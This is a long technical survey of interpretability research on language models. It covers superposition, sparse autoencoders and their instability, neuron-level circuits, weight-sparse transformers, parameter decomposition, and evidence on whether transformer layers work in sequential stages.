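With three features, two dimensions and b = 0, the columns of W can be three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, x is (1, 0, 0) and h is the first arrow. The dot products of h with the three arrows are (1, −0.5, −0.5). The max step changes the negative numbers to 0, which recovers x exactly.

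If the first two features are active together, each gets a reading of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the third gets −1. The output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so both features return at half strength. If all three are active, the arrows cancel and the output is zero.

The arrangement therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and is present with probability p, independently of the others. The network could instead store two features on perpendicular axes and give up on the third, always guessing its average, p. The average squared error is 1.5p²(1 + p) with three overlapping arrows and p(1 − p) with one feature dropped:

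| How often each feature is present | Error with three overlapping arrows | Error with one feature dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 33% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

Below one in three, overlap wins, and at 5% it wins by a factor of 12. This is superposition in its simplest form.

The max step is essential. Without it, even a single active feature comes back as (1, −0.5, −0.5). Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network balances two costs, written here for equally important features:

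Σᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from overlap. The three arrows give a total loss of 0 + 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, while dropping one feature gives 1 + 0 = 1. A linear network should therefore drop one feature, no matter how rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues trained their network on five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and the results were what this arithmetic suggests. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all the features equally important and still describes an intermediate phase, in which some features are left out and the stored ones overlap.

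Large models have much more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones, but they also wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Superposition without polysemantic neurons, and the reverse

Superposition is only one explanation for polysemantic neurons, and each can occur without the other.

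Suppose a layer has two neurons, which can take negative values as in many current models, and two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are perpendicular, so the layer has room for both features without overlap, but the first neuron still responds to both. Rotating the axes 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this under superposition, because there are more features than axes. Conversely, the residual stream has no max step to single out its separate entries, so it has no neurons in this sense, but it can still hold features in superposition.

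A neuron can also look polysemantic because the researcher is looking for the wrong concepts. A network can multiply x and y by computing (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. A neuron that tracks x + y is active when either number is large, so a researcher who expects one neuron for x and one for y sees two unrelated triggers.

The many polysemantic neurons in language models are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. Superposition probably explains a good share of them, but a tool's success in handling polysemantic neurons doesn't show that superposition is the cause.

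### How a sparse autoencoder works

If models do store features as overlapping arrows, we could read a model by finding the arrows. That is the job of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is an activation vector from the model and z is a much longer list of feature strengths. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a sum of the few directions that are active. Training minimises

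|h − ĥ|² + α × (penalty on z)

where the penalty is often the sum of the strengths and α sets how much it counts. A popular variant, TopK, simply keeps the k largest strengths.

The three arrows show why this can work. Describing one of them, (−0.5, 0.87), along the ordinary axes takes two numbers whose sizes add up to 1.37. An SAE that has the arrow among its directions needs only a single strength of 1. This lowers the penalty, so training favours the arrow even though nobody specified the features in advance.

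In 2023 two groups, one of them at Anthropic, applied SAEs to small language models. By mid-2024, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. SAEs became the standard tool because they followed directly from the theory, needed no labels, and could find things that nobody had thought to look for. Automatic descriptions also fitted their features better than they fitted neurons. For tracing circuits, researchers developed a closely related tool, the transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input and so can stand in for the MLP.

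### Features that split, go missing and change

An SAE produces a list of features whatever it is trained on, so those features may not be the ones the model uses. The first reason for doubt is reconstruction error. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) cites an SAE with 16 million features whose output replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4. The patched model did only as well as GPT-4 had done after 10% of its training compute.

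#### Splitting and absorption

Features tend to split when researchers increase the number the tool can use. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same small model. Nearly all the features were in use at both sizes, and a check of their directions showed that the larger transcoders were mostly splitting old features, not finding new ones. In the extreme, a transcoder could have one feature for every training example, and would then memorise the data without explaining anything.

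Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model has one direction for animals and a perpendicular one for what is specific to elephants. A sentence about an elephant activates both with strength 1, for a total sparsity penalty of 2. If the SAE learns a single direction that combines them, that direction activates with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the general "animal" feature doesn't activate on elephants. Someone who uses it to detect animals will miss every elephant. The penalty researchers chose causes this gap, so the gap isn't evidence of how the model represents animals.

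#### Different features from different seeds

An SAE's training starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. For an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The TopK variant was more sensitive to the seed than the older kind trained with a sparsity penalty. They concluded that SAE features are a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

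Gerasimov and colleagues studied the features that don't reappear across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted two features as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features were either stable, appearing in nearly every run, or unstable, appearing in hardly any. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable features also tended to have shallower descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

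This is more encouraging for SAEs than the 30% figure. Taken together, the unstable features also covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. The individual features differed between runs, like axes drawn at different angles on the same sheet of paper, so no single one of them is a fact about the space.

A model may store some concepts in more than one dimension. Suppose it places the seven days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE can cover the circle with five, seven or twelve directions, and none of these is the correct number. Gerasimov and colleagues credit Bhalla and colleagues (2026) with the general argument that concepts with several dimensions allow several valid sets of SAE features, so we should expect SAEs trained with different random seeds to learn different features.

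#### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and automatic methods still produced plausible descriptions for many of the features. These networks had learned nothing about language, but random weights presumably preserve some of the structure in the input text. A feature that responds to legal terms may therefore reflect the text more than the model. Researchers can check for this by running the same analysis on a random network and reporting what the trained network adds.

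#### Repairs

Some of these faults have partial remedies. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed duplicates, and built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAEs were more stable and reconstructed the activations almost as well as before. Others have tied features to the data, sorted them by how often they are active, or trained an ordered list in which the first features have to reconstruct the activations reasonably well on their own. These repairs make two runs more likely to agree. Agreement is necessary if the features are the model's own, but it isn't sufficient, because both runs could produce the same artefact.

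### When a simple probe works better

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training. A linear probe on the raw activations did better than probes that used SAE features, and it took little compute. Partly for this reason, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Sharkey called this work the last straw for the second wave.

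Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similarly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAEs did not improve on ordinary logistic regression across 113 classification tasks. They also tried using SAEs to find spurious correlations and bad data, which looked promising at first, but simple methods did about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say this happened repeatedly: "we were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", and then a strong baseline removed the advantage. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

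One objection is that the comparison was unfair to SAEs, because the probe learns from labelled examples of what it has to detect, while an SAE is trained without labels. SAE features also lose some of the information in the activations, so a probe that uses them starts at a disadvantage. Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the DeepMind results, argued that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not help a classifier to generalise. On his view, the experiments are weaker evidence about SAEs than about whether interpretability was ever likely to help with this task.

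A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision was based on several failed applications and the known faults of SAEs, not on this one experiment. He would have accepted a slightly worse score, but a clear gap suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concept, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAE was poor.

Marks preferred tests in which people use their understanding of the features. He and his colleagues had removed the features related to gender from a classifier that guesses professions from short biographies, without using any data labelled by gender. Simply deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks said this made him less confident the method would succeed on harder cases, though he still thought the general argument for it was sound.

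By the end, the two sides mostly agreed. Marks accepted that SAEs, like clustering and similar methods, make partial sense of data and don't reveal a model's "true" directions. He had always treated them that way, but he acknowledged that many people had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of the model and now had a lot to reconsider. Given the evidence from seeds, splitting and probes, the modest view is right. SAEs are good for suggesting hypotheses, which then need other tests.

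### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers had moved from neurons to sparse features partly because circuits built from neurons seemed far too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that much of the difference in size between neuron circuits and feature circuits came from how earlier studies had compared them.

They used sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". There were four sentence patterns, and each had 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences for finding a circuit and 40 more for testing it. To test a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, they froze every unit outside it at its average value and measured m, the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one:

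faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

In m(nothing), all the units are frozen. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone accounts for the model's preference. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit frozen and the other units running. It should be 0, because the units outside the circuit should not be able to produce the preference on their own.

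#### Two changes to the method

Earlier studies had often measured "neurons" in the wrong place, using the entries of the MLP's output vector. In the worked example, the two neurons had the values 1 and 0, but these studies would have used the output entries, 0 and 3. Each output entry adds up contributions from all the neurons, and nothing in the architecture gives it a role of its own. When Arora and colleagues used the actual neurons, which are the values before the output projection, the circuits became about 100 times smaller, closing most of the gap with SAEs.

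The other change was in how researchers choose the neurons. Testing every possible circuit would take too long, so they estimate each neuron's contribution by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the neuron's values on the sentence and on the paired sentence. The gradient can change from one value to the other, so the usual method, integrated gradients, averages it at several steps between them. The result can be noisy in deep models.

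Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP instead. It holds the attention weights, the rescaling factors and the curved part of each neuron's function at the values they have on the given sentence. Only sums and products remain, so one gradient is enough. A neuron in Llama multiplies two values computed from the same input. If both values are x, the output is x², but the gradient times the input is 2x², twice the output. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product. These simplifications are used only to pick the neurons, and the final test runs on the unmodified model.

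With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, as good as circuits of the same size made from SAE features. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 neurons at each token. The results were similar in two Gemma 2 models. Using neurons also requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error.

#### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues then traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question Anthropic researchers had studied in a Claude model using transcoders. Arora and colleagues' method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. Only the intervention on the "state"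 group left the model's first choice unchanged.

One neuron in layer 23 belonged to the "say a capital" group. In most of 50 questions about state capitals, varying this neuron's strength could switch the model's answer from the capital to the name of the state. By the standard of the GPT-2 neuron that promotes "an", this neuron has a real and fairly specific function.

#### How much of the neuron picture comes back

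These results show that neurons are useful units for tracing a circuit after all. Anyone who proposes a new set of features now has to show that it does better than neurons, measured in the right place. But the results don't show that each neuron stands for a concept. The circuit for choosing between two forms of a verb has some 200 neurons, which is a lot for a person to read through, even if it is few for a computer. Arora and colleagues say that their circuits are still too big for people to interpret easily, and they could read the Dallas circuit only after picking 23 of 257 neurons by hand. The 200 neurons are also not the whole mechanism, because all the attention heads kept running during the tests.

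A small circuit found by freezing many units may give the right answer for the wrong reason, because the effects of the frozen units can happen to cancel. Arora and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing neurons for their estimated contribution, testing completeness, and using new sentences. But the new sentences follow the same four patterns as the old ones.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, explain that neurons and learned features can do equally well because many of the learned features are neurons. They looked for transcoder features whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these made up 6% of features in the smallest model and 37% in the largest, but accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations.

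They also connect this to the way features change with the random seed. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in the seed. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both runs. For comparison, the layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 if positive and negative values count separately. In the smaller transcoders most of the recurring features were copies of neurons, and in the largest nearly half were. With the TopK method, many of the other features had barely moved from their random starting directions. This can't fully explain the differences between seeds, because with another training method most of the features in use moved.

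Neurons detect finer concepts less well than transcoder features do. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common two-word phrases and selected the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each one. The transcoder feature activated most strongly on the phrase itself for 75.6% of the phrases, compared with close to zero for neurons. Neurons also looked as coherent as transcoder features at their strongest activations but much less coherent over their full range, like the hypothetical football neuron. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons, and transcoder features that mixed a few neurons represented "red" more cleanly.

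The best unit depends on the task. Neurons work well for tracing circuits in late layers, learned features work well for specific phrases, and a plain probe works well for detecting something that people can label. This supports Williams and colleagues, who doubted that a network has one correct set of parts.

### Models trained with few connections

Another way to deal with tangled features is to train a model that has fewer of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others.

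They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as many parts as they could while keeping the error below a limit, fixing each removed part at its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for closing a quotation has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so the last token attends to the opening mark and copies its type. For this task in this model, attention does work as a lookup and two neurons do stand for concepts.

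A second circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The prediction was correct, which is much better evidence for the circuit than a tidy diagram, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

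Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading models.. In the sparse models, circuits for harder tasks still contained some polysemantic nodes. To learn about an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two. Changing the quotation signal in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's output, but these results are preliminary.

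#### Doubts about the circuits

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Another researcher repeated the work with models trained on simple stories and found that this imperfection matters. Sparse models usually did have smaller circuits, which looked sensible. But the same procedure also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she". It was over 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned such a rule.

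In a second test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" in sentences with two names. The researcher searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. Many of these circuits used the gender of the wrong name and reversed it, which gives the right answer only when the genders differ. They failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model still got 81% of those sentences right, so it can't have worked that way.

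Freezing nodes at zero made these circuits smaller than using averages did, but it may also have made them less faithful, so the failures don't carry over directly to the OpenAI circuits. The failures also concern the method of extracting a circuit, so they don't settle whether sparse training is a good idea. But they show that a small, accurate and readable circuit can misrepresent the model it came from.

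### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition, the method that Sharkey hoped would contribute to a third wave, decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) tested a version of it on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies an improved version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

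The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads one direction, v_c, from its input and writes one direction, u_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. As Sharkey described, the pieces have to add up to the original weights, and any one input should need only a few of them. The improved version also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the other pieces are partly or wholly removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

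This requirement is meant to prevent feature splitting. Suppose the method split one piece into ten specialised ones and counted only one of them as necessary for each input. The test would sometimes leave several of the other nine switched on, and the output would be too large and point in the wrong direction. Bushnaq and colleagues checked this by varying the number of available pieces from half the usual number to four times as many. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the transcoders used almost all the pieces available to them.

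The pieces are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. A language model judge scored similarly for both when it had to spot the one example that didn't belong among several that activated a piece or feature. At any position in a text, the model needs about 205 pieces, or 2% of those in use. The method also works on attention, which has been difficult for SAEs and transcoders. One piece of a key matrix responds to the word "it", and one piece of a query matrix responds to forms of "to be". Most such pieces are spread over all the heads in a layer, so the attention head may be no more natural a unit than the neuron.

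The decomposition is still far from exact. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that each input supposedly needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. An adversary given 20 steps to find a harmful combination of the supposedly unneeded pieces did moderate damage, but one given 320 steps wrecked the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such attacks is the right goal, because an adversary can exploit random noise in parts of the model that hardly matter. They leave open how much resistance would be enough.

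## Whether layers carry out successive stages of reasoning

In the pipeline picture of a transformer, each layer completes one stage of the work and passes its result to the next. Researchers looked for such stages in language models partly because they had already found them in image networks.

### From edges and objects to grammar

In the visual system, neurons in the early areas respond to edges and bars, deeper ones to simple shapes, and still deeper ones to whole objects. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) describes how computer vision adopted this arrangement, both in hand-built programs and in neural networks. Barez and colleagues recount that Zeiler and Fergus found a similar arrangement in AlexNet, an image classifier whose early layers detected edges and whose deeper layers responded to increasingly complex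 patterns. AlexNet is also wired in successive stages, since each layer receives only the output of the layer before it.

Older language-processing programs analysed a sentence in a pipeline of steps. They tagged each word as a noun, a verb and so on, worked out the grammar, identified names, established who did what to whom, and linked expressions that refer to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers contain this information in the same order.

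They trained probes for eight tasks of this kind. Each probe received only BERT's vectors for the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT, whose weights stayed fixed. One of their two measures lets a probe read all the layers at once, as a weighted average:

input to the probe = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, γ is a learned scale, and the weights s_ℓ are positive and sum to 1. The weights are trained together with the probe. The weighted average of the layer numbers, Σ ℓ s_ℓ, indicates which layers are most useful to the probe.

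The other measure uses a series of probes. Probe ℓ can read layers 0 to ℓ, and Δ_ℓ is the improvement in its score over probe ℓ − 1. The expected layer is

Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

with both sums starting at layer 1. This estimates the depth at which a typical example becomes solvable, leaving aside examples that a probe can label from the words alone.

On the 24-layer BERT, both measures gave the traditional order: parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference. The 12-layer BERT had the same general order, with each task at roughly the same relative depth.

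### What the averages hide

A task's expected layer is an average of layers, weighted by how much each improves performance, so it may not mark a stage where the model carries out the task. Suppose half the improvement on one task comes at layer 1 and half at layer 11, while all the improvement on another comes at layer 6. Both tasks have an expected layer of 6, but layer 6 adds no improvement on the first.

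Tenney and colleagues found that information about grammar was mostly in a few layers, while performance on semantic relations improved gradually across nearly all of them. On many tasks, scores rose most in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The researchers think the early gains come from easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow cues.

Some individual sentences also departed from the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes for semantic roles had identified "toronto" as the thing being "smoked". The semantic role, supposedly a later step, was therefore identified before the entity label was settled. The paper reports this, but its title mentions only the pipeline.

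de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the analysis with a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. Both roughly followed the pipeline. But when the researchers broke part-of-speech tagging down by tag, it stopped looking like a single step. The probes recognised nouns early and verbs later, and in the last layers they became worse at telling adjectives and adverbs apart. The overall peak had concealed this, partly because tagging is so easy: for 85% of the words, every probe at every layer of both models was right.

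Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the English results in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and concluded that the evidence didn't establish a separation by layers. They found stronger regularities when they also considered a token's position in the sentence, and doubted that depth was the best way to explain BERT.

A more basic problem with probes is that they are themselves trained. Hewitt and Liang (2019) demonstrated this with control tasks, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat", say, always had label 17, and trained a probe to predict the labels. Training would not lead a BERT-like model to represent these labels, but a powerful enough probe can memorise them from the identity of the word. A probe's accuracy on grammar therefore means little until we know how well the same kind of probe does on random labels.

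Passing this control still doesn't show that the model uses the information. Tenney and colleagues acknowledged this limit and recommended combining probes with studies of behaviour. Probe scores that follow an order across layers are therefore compatible with a pipeline, but also with a model in which much of what the probes find goes unused.

### A sum over paths

The wiring of a transformer gives another reason for doubt. Each layer adds to its input, whereas a layer of AlexNet replaces it. Suppose for simplicity that the layers are linear, so that layer 1 multiplies its input by a matrix F₁ and adds the result, and layer 2 does the same with F₂. For an input x, the output is

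(I + F₂)(I + F₁)x = (I + F₁ + F₂ + F₂F₁)x

where I leaves a vector unchanged. The four terms are four paths from input to output. In F₂F₁, the second layer works on the first layer's result, as in a pipeline. In F₂, it works directly on the input. Without the additions, only F₂F₁ would remain.

Each additional layer doubles the number of paths, because a path can go either through the layer or around it. A model with L layers therefore has 2^L paths, or about 8 × 10²⁸ for GPT-3, which has 96 layers. Most paths go through about half the layers. Veit and colleagues calculated that in an image network with 54 blocks of this kind, over 95% of the paths go through between 19 and 35 blocks.

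Real layers aren't linear, so the paths don't simply add up. In the worked example, the first neuron adds the entries of its input and subtracts 3. It would stay at zero if it received only the token's starting vector, (1, 0), or only attention's output, (2, 1). Their sum, (3, 1), brings it to 1, and it then adds 3 to the score of "mouse", which neither path would have done alone.

The exact output of two layers is x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)). The second layer reads the sum of the original input and the first layer's result, and its weights determine how much it uses of each. Elhage and colleagues proposed measuring directly how much a later layer uses an earlier layer's result. If the earlier layer writes with the matrix W_out and the later one reads with W_in, the product W_in W_out describes what the later layer reads from the earlier one, however many layers lie between them.

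They also tested how much the longer paths matter in a small two-layer model that has only attention. They recorded the attention weights, held them fixed so that the expansion was exact, and removed the paths in which one head moves information that another has already moved. This had little effect on the model's predictions. But where some second-layer heads attended depended on the first layer's output, and the test missed this dependence because it held the weights fixed. The model therefore did some, but far from all, of its computation in sequence.

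### Deleting, swapping and shuffling layers

If each layer depends on the completed output of the layer before it, removing any layer should ruin the result. Veit and colleagues tested this on trained image networks. The accuracy of VGG, which has no skip connections, fell to chance whichever of its 15 layers they removed. Removing a single block from a 110-layer residual network hardly changed its accuracy, apart from a modest loss at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. With ten of its 54 blocks removed, the residual network kept only about one in a thousand of its paths but still classified around 80% of the images correctly.

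Transformers behave similarly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that removing any other had a nearly imperceptible effect. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, and swapping layers in the middle of the network did less harm than deleting them. Changing the first layer was again disastrous. Lad and colleagues suspect that it works more like an extension of the table of token vectors than an ordinary layer.

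In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made more drastic changes to Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They left the first and last layers unchanged and rearranged an increasing number of those in between, without retraining.

| Change to the middle layers | Typical result across tasks |
|---|---|
| Random order | Gradual decline, one of the two mildest changes |
| Reverse order | Gradual decline |
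| All run side by side, with their outputs averaged | Gradual decline, but steep on maths problems |
| Skipped | Gradual decline, worse than any of the above |
| All replaced by copies of the centre layer | Rapid fall to the level of guessing |

The last row shows that the middle layers don't all do the same thing, though many of them can still contribute when they run in a different order. But scores for mathematics and abstract reasoning fell much faster than scores for common-sense sentence completion, as one would expect if only some tasks require steps to follow each other.

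Sun and colleagues offer their own picture, which they call a tool for thinking rather than a theory. They compare the layers to painters on an assembly line. Each painter receives the canvas, adds a few strokes if there is something to add, and passes it on. If some of the painters change places, the line still produces a recognisable painting, although the background may end up on top of the foreground.

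Lad and colleagues kept the idea of stages but made them much broader. They propose that a model first combines neighbouring tokens into words and names, then builds up features of the text, then turns these into predictions, and finally removes unlikely candidates. This fits the observations that heads in early layers attend more to nearby tokens, that neurons promoting particular next words appear in the second half of the model, and that neurons suppressing words dominate at the end. But the boundaries are fuzzy, stages can overlap, and the model may process any particular token differently. This is only loosely a pipeline, because each stage spans many layers and no single layer has a fixed task.

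### Reading predictions from the middle

Part of the evidence for these stages comes from the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The method takes the residual stream after some layer ℓ and treats it as though it were the final one:

prediction after layer ℓ = softmax(norm(h_ℓ) W_U)

W_U contains the token vectors that the model uses to score possible next words, and norm is the model's final rescaling step. Applying norm and then W_U to the output of each layer in turn produces a sequence of predictions that often looks like a line of thought.

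The worked example shows how such a sequence can be misread. After attention, the stream is (3, 1), and the lens gives "dog" 67%, "of" 24% and "mouse" 9%. After the MLP, the stream is (3, 4), and "mouse" has 73%. The 3 in the first entry also helped to activate the neuron that produced "mouse". The lens counts it as support for "dog" only because the token vector of "dog" happens to point that way. A reader who sees only the lens output could wrongly conclude that the model first chose "dog" and then switched to "mouse".

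The logit lens assumes that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the output. This is plausible, since all the layers add to the same stream, but nothing in the architecture guarantees it. An early layer could write its result along a direction that W_U doesn't decode into meaningful tokens, and a later layer could convert it into one that W_U does.

Sun and colleagues found partial support for shared coordinates. The middle layers can still function when given each other's outputs, and the vectors at different middle layers point in similar directions. The second finding is weaker evidence, because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vectors before and after it share a term. They also found that the first few layers and the last one or two differ from the middle ones. This complicates the use of the logit lens, which reads the middle layers in the coordinates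 of the last.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions* presents the tuned lens, which corrects for this with a trained translation for each layer. But a trained translation is a kind of probe, so it may find information that the model doesn't use in that form. Elhage and colleagues preferred to multiply each component's own output by W_U to see what it contributes to the scores, because the stream is only a running total of those outputs.

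### How later layers make up for damage

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed statements about facts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the model's chosen word. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

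The total effect should be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. In one example, McGrath and colleagues knocked out the attention in layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 then contributed much more than before. The late MLPs, which normally lower the leading word's score, also compensated by lowering it less when attention had raised it less.

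Suppose a layer adds 3 to the score of "baseball". If a researcher ablates the layer, a later attention layer adds 2 instead of 1, and a late MLP subtracts 0.5 instead of 1. The score falls by only 1.5, so a researcher who relies on ablation will underestimate the layer's contribution by half.

This model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for such repair. The repair was incomplete, since on average the damage still lowered the score. McGrath and colleagues call their individual examples largely anecdotal, though the two measures disagreed across the whole set of prompts. The backup heads in the GPT-2 circuit for "Mary" are another example of this effect.

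Self-repair makes the deletion experiments harder to interpret. A model may do well without layer 18 because layer 18 did little, or because layer 20 compensated for its absence. In the second case, the layers are more closely connected than the small drop in performance suggests, since layer 20's output changes when layer 18's contribution is missing from the residual stream.

### How much of their depth models use

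Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined whether deeper models take more steps or just smaller ones. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems, where one would most expect steps to build on each other. Around the middle of the network, the layers' additions became small compared with the residual stream and began to reinforce what was already there instead of erasing it. At about the same point, the logit lens's predictions began to approach the model's final prediction.

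To find out which layers depend on which, they skipped one layer and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed:

change in layer l = |(contribution with s skipped) − (normal contribution)| / |normal contribution|

where s is the skipped layer. Skipping a layer in the first half altered the work of many later layers. Skipping one in the second half altered little, and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The late layers were still important for the word the model was about to produce. They appear to adjust that prediction more or less independently of each other.

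Csordás and colleagues next compared easy and hard problems. If models solve problems in steps, problems with more steps should make more use of the later layers. They calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in factual questions, though they had only 20 examples at each level. They also trained linear maps from the layers of a small Qwen model to those of a larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model were a stretched version of the smaller.

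*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended this to models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. These models solve harder problems, but the share of their layers that counted as effective was no larger. Their advantage seems to come from producing more text, since every new token gives the model another pass through all its layers.

How large the effective share is depends heavily on the definition. Hu and colleagues used three: the point where layers switch from erasing to reinforcing, the point where the logit lens has covered half its distance from the final prediction, and the point where the lens's top five words first overlap by more than 30% with the final five. On the school mathematics problems, the results as a share of total depth were:

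| Model | Switch to reinforcing | Half the distance | Overlap in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen 1.5B | 61% | 7% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 86% | 89% |
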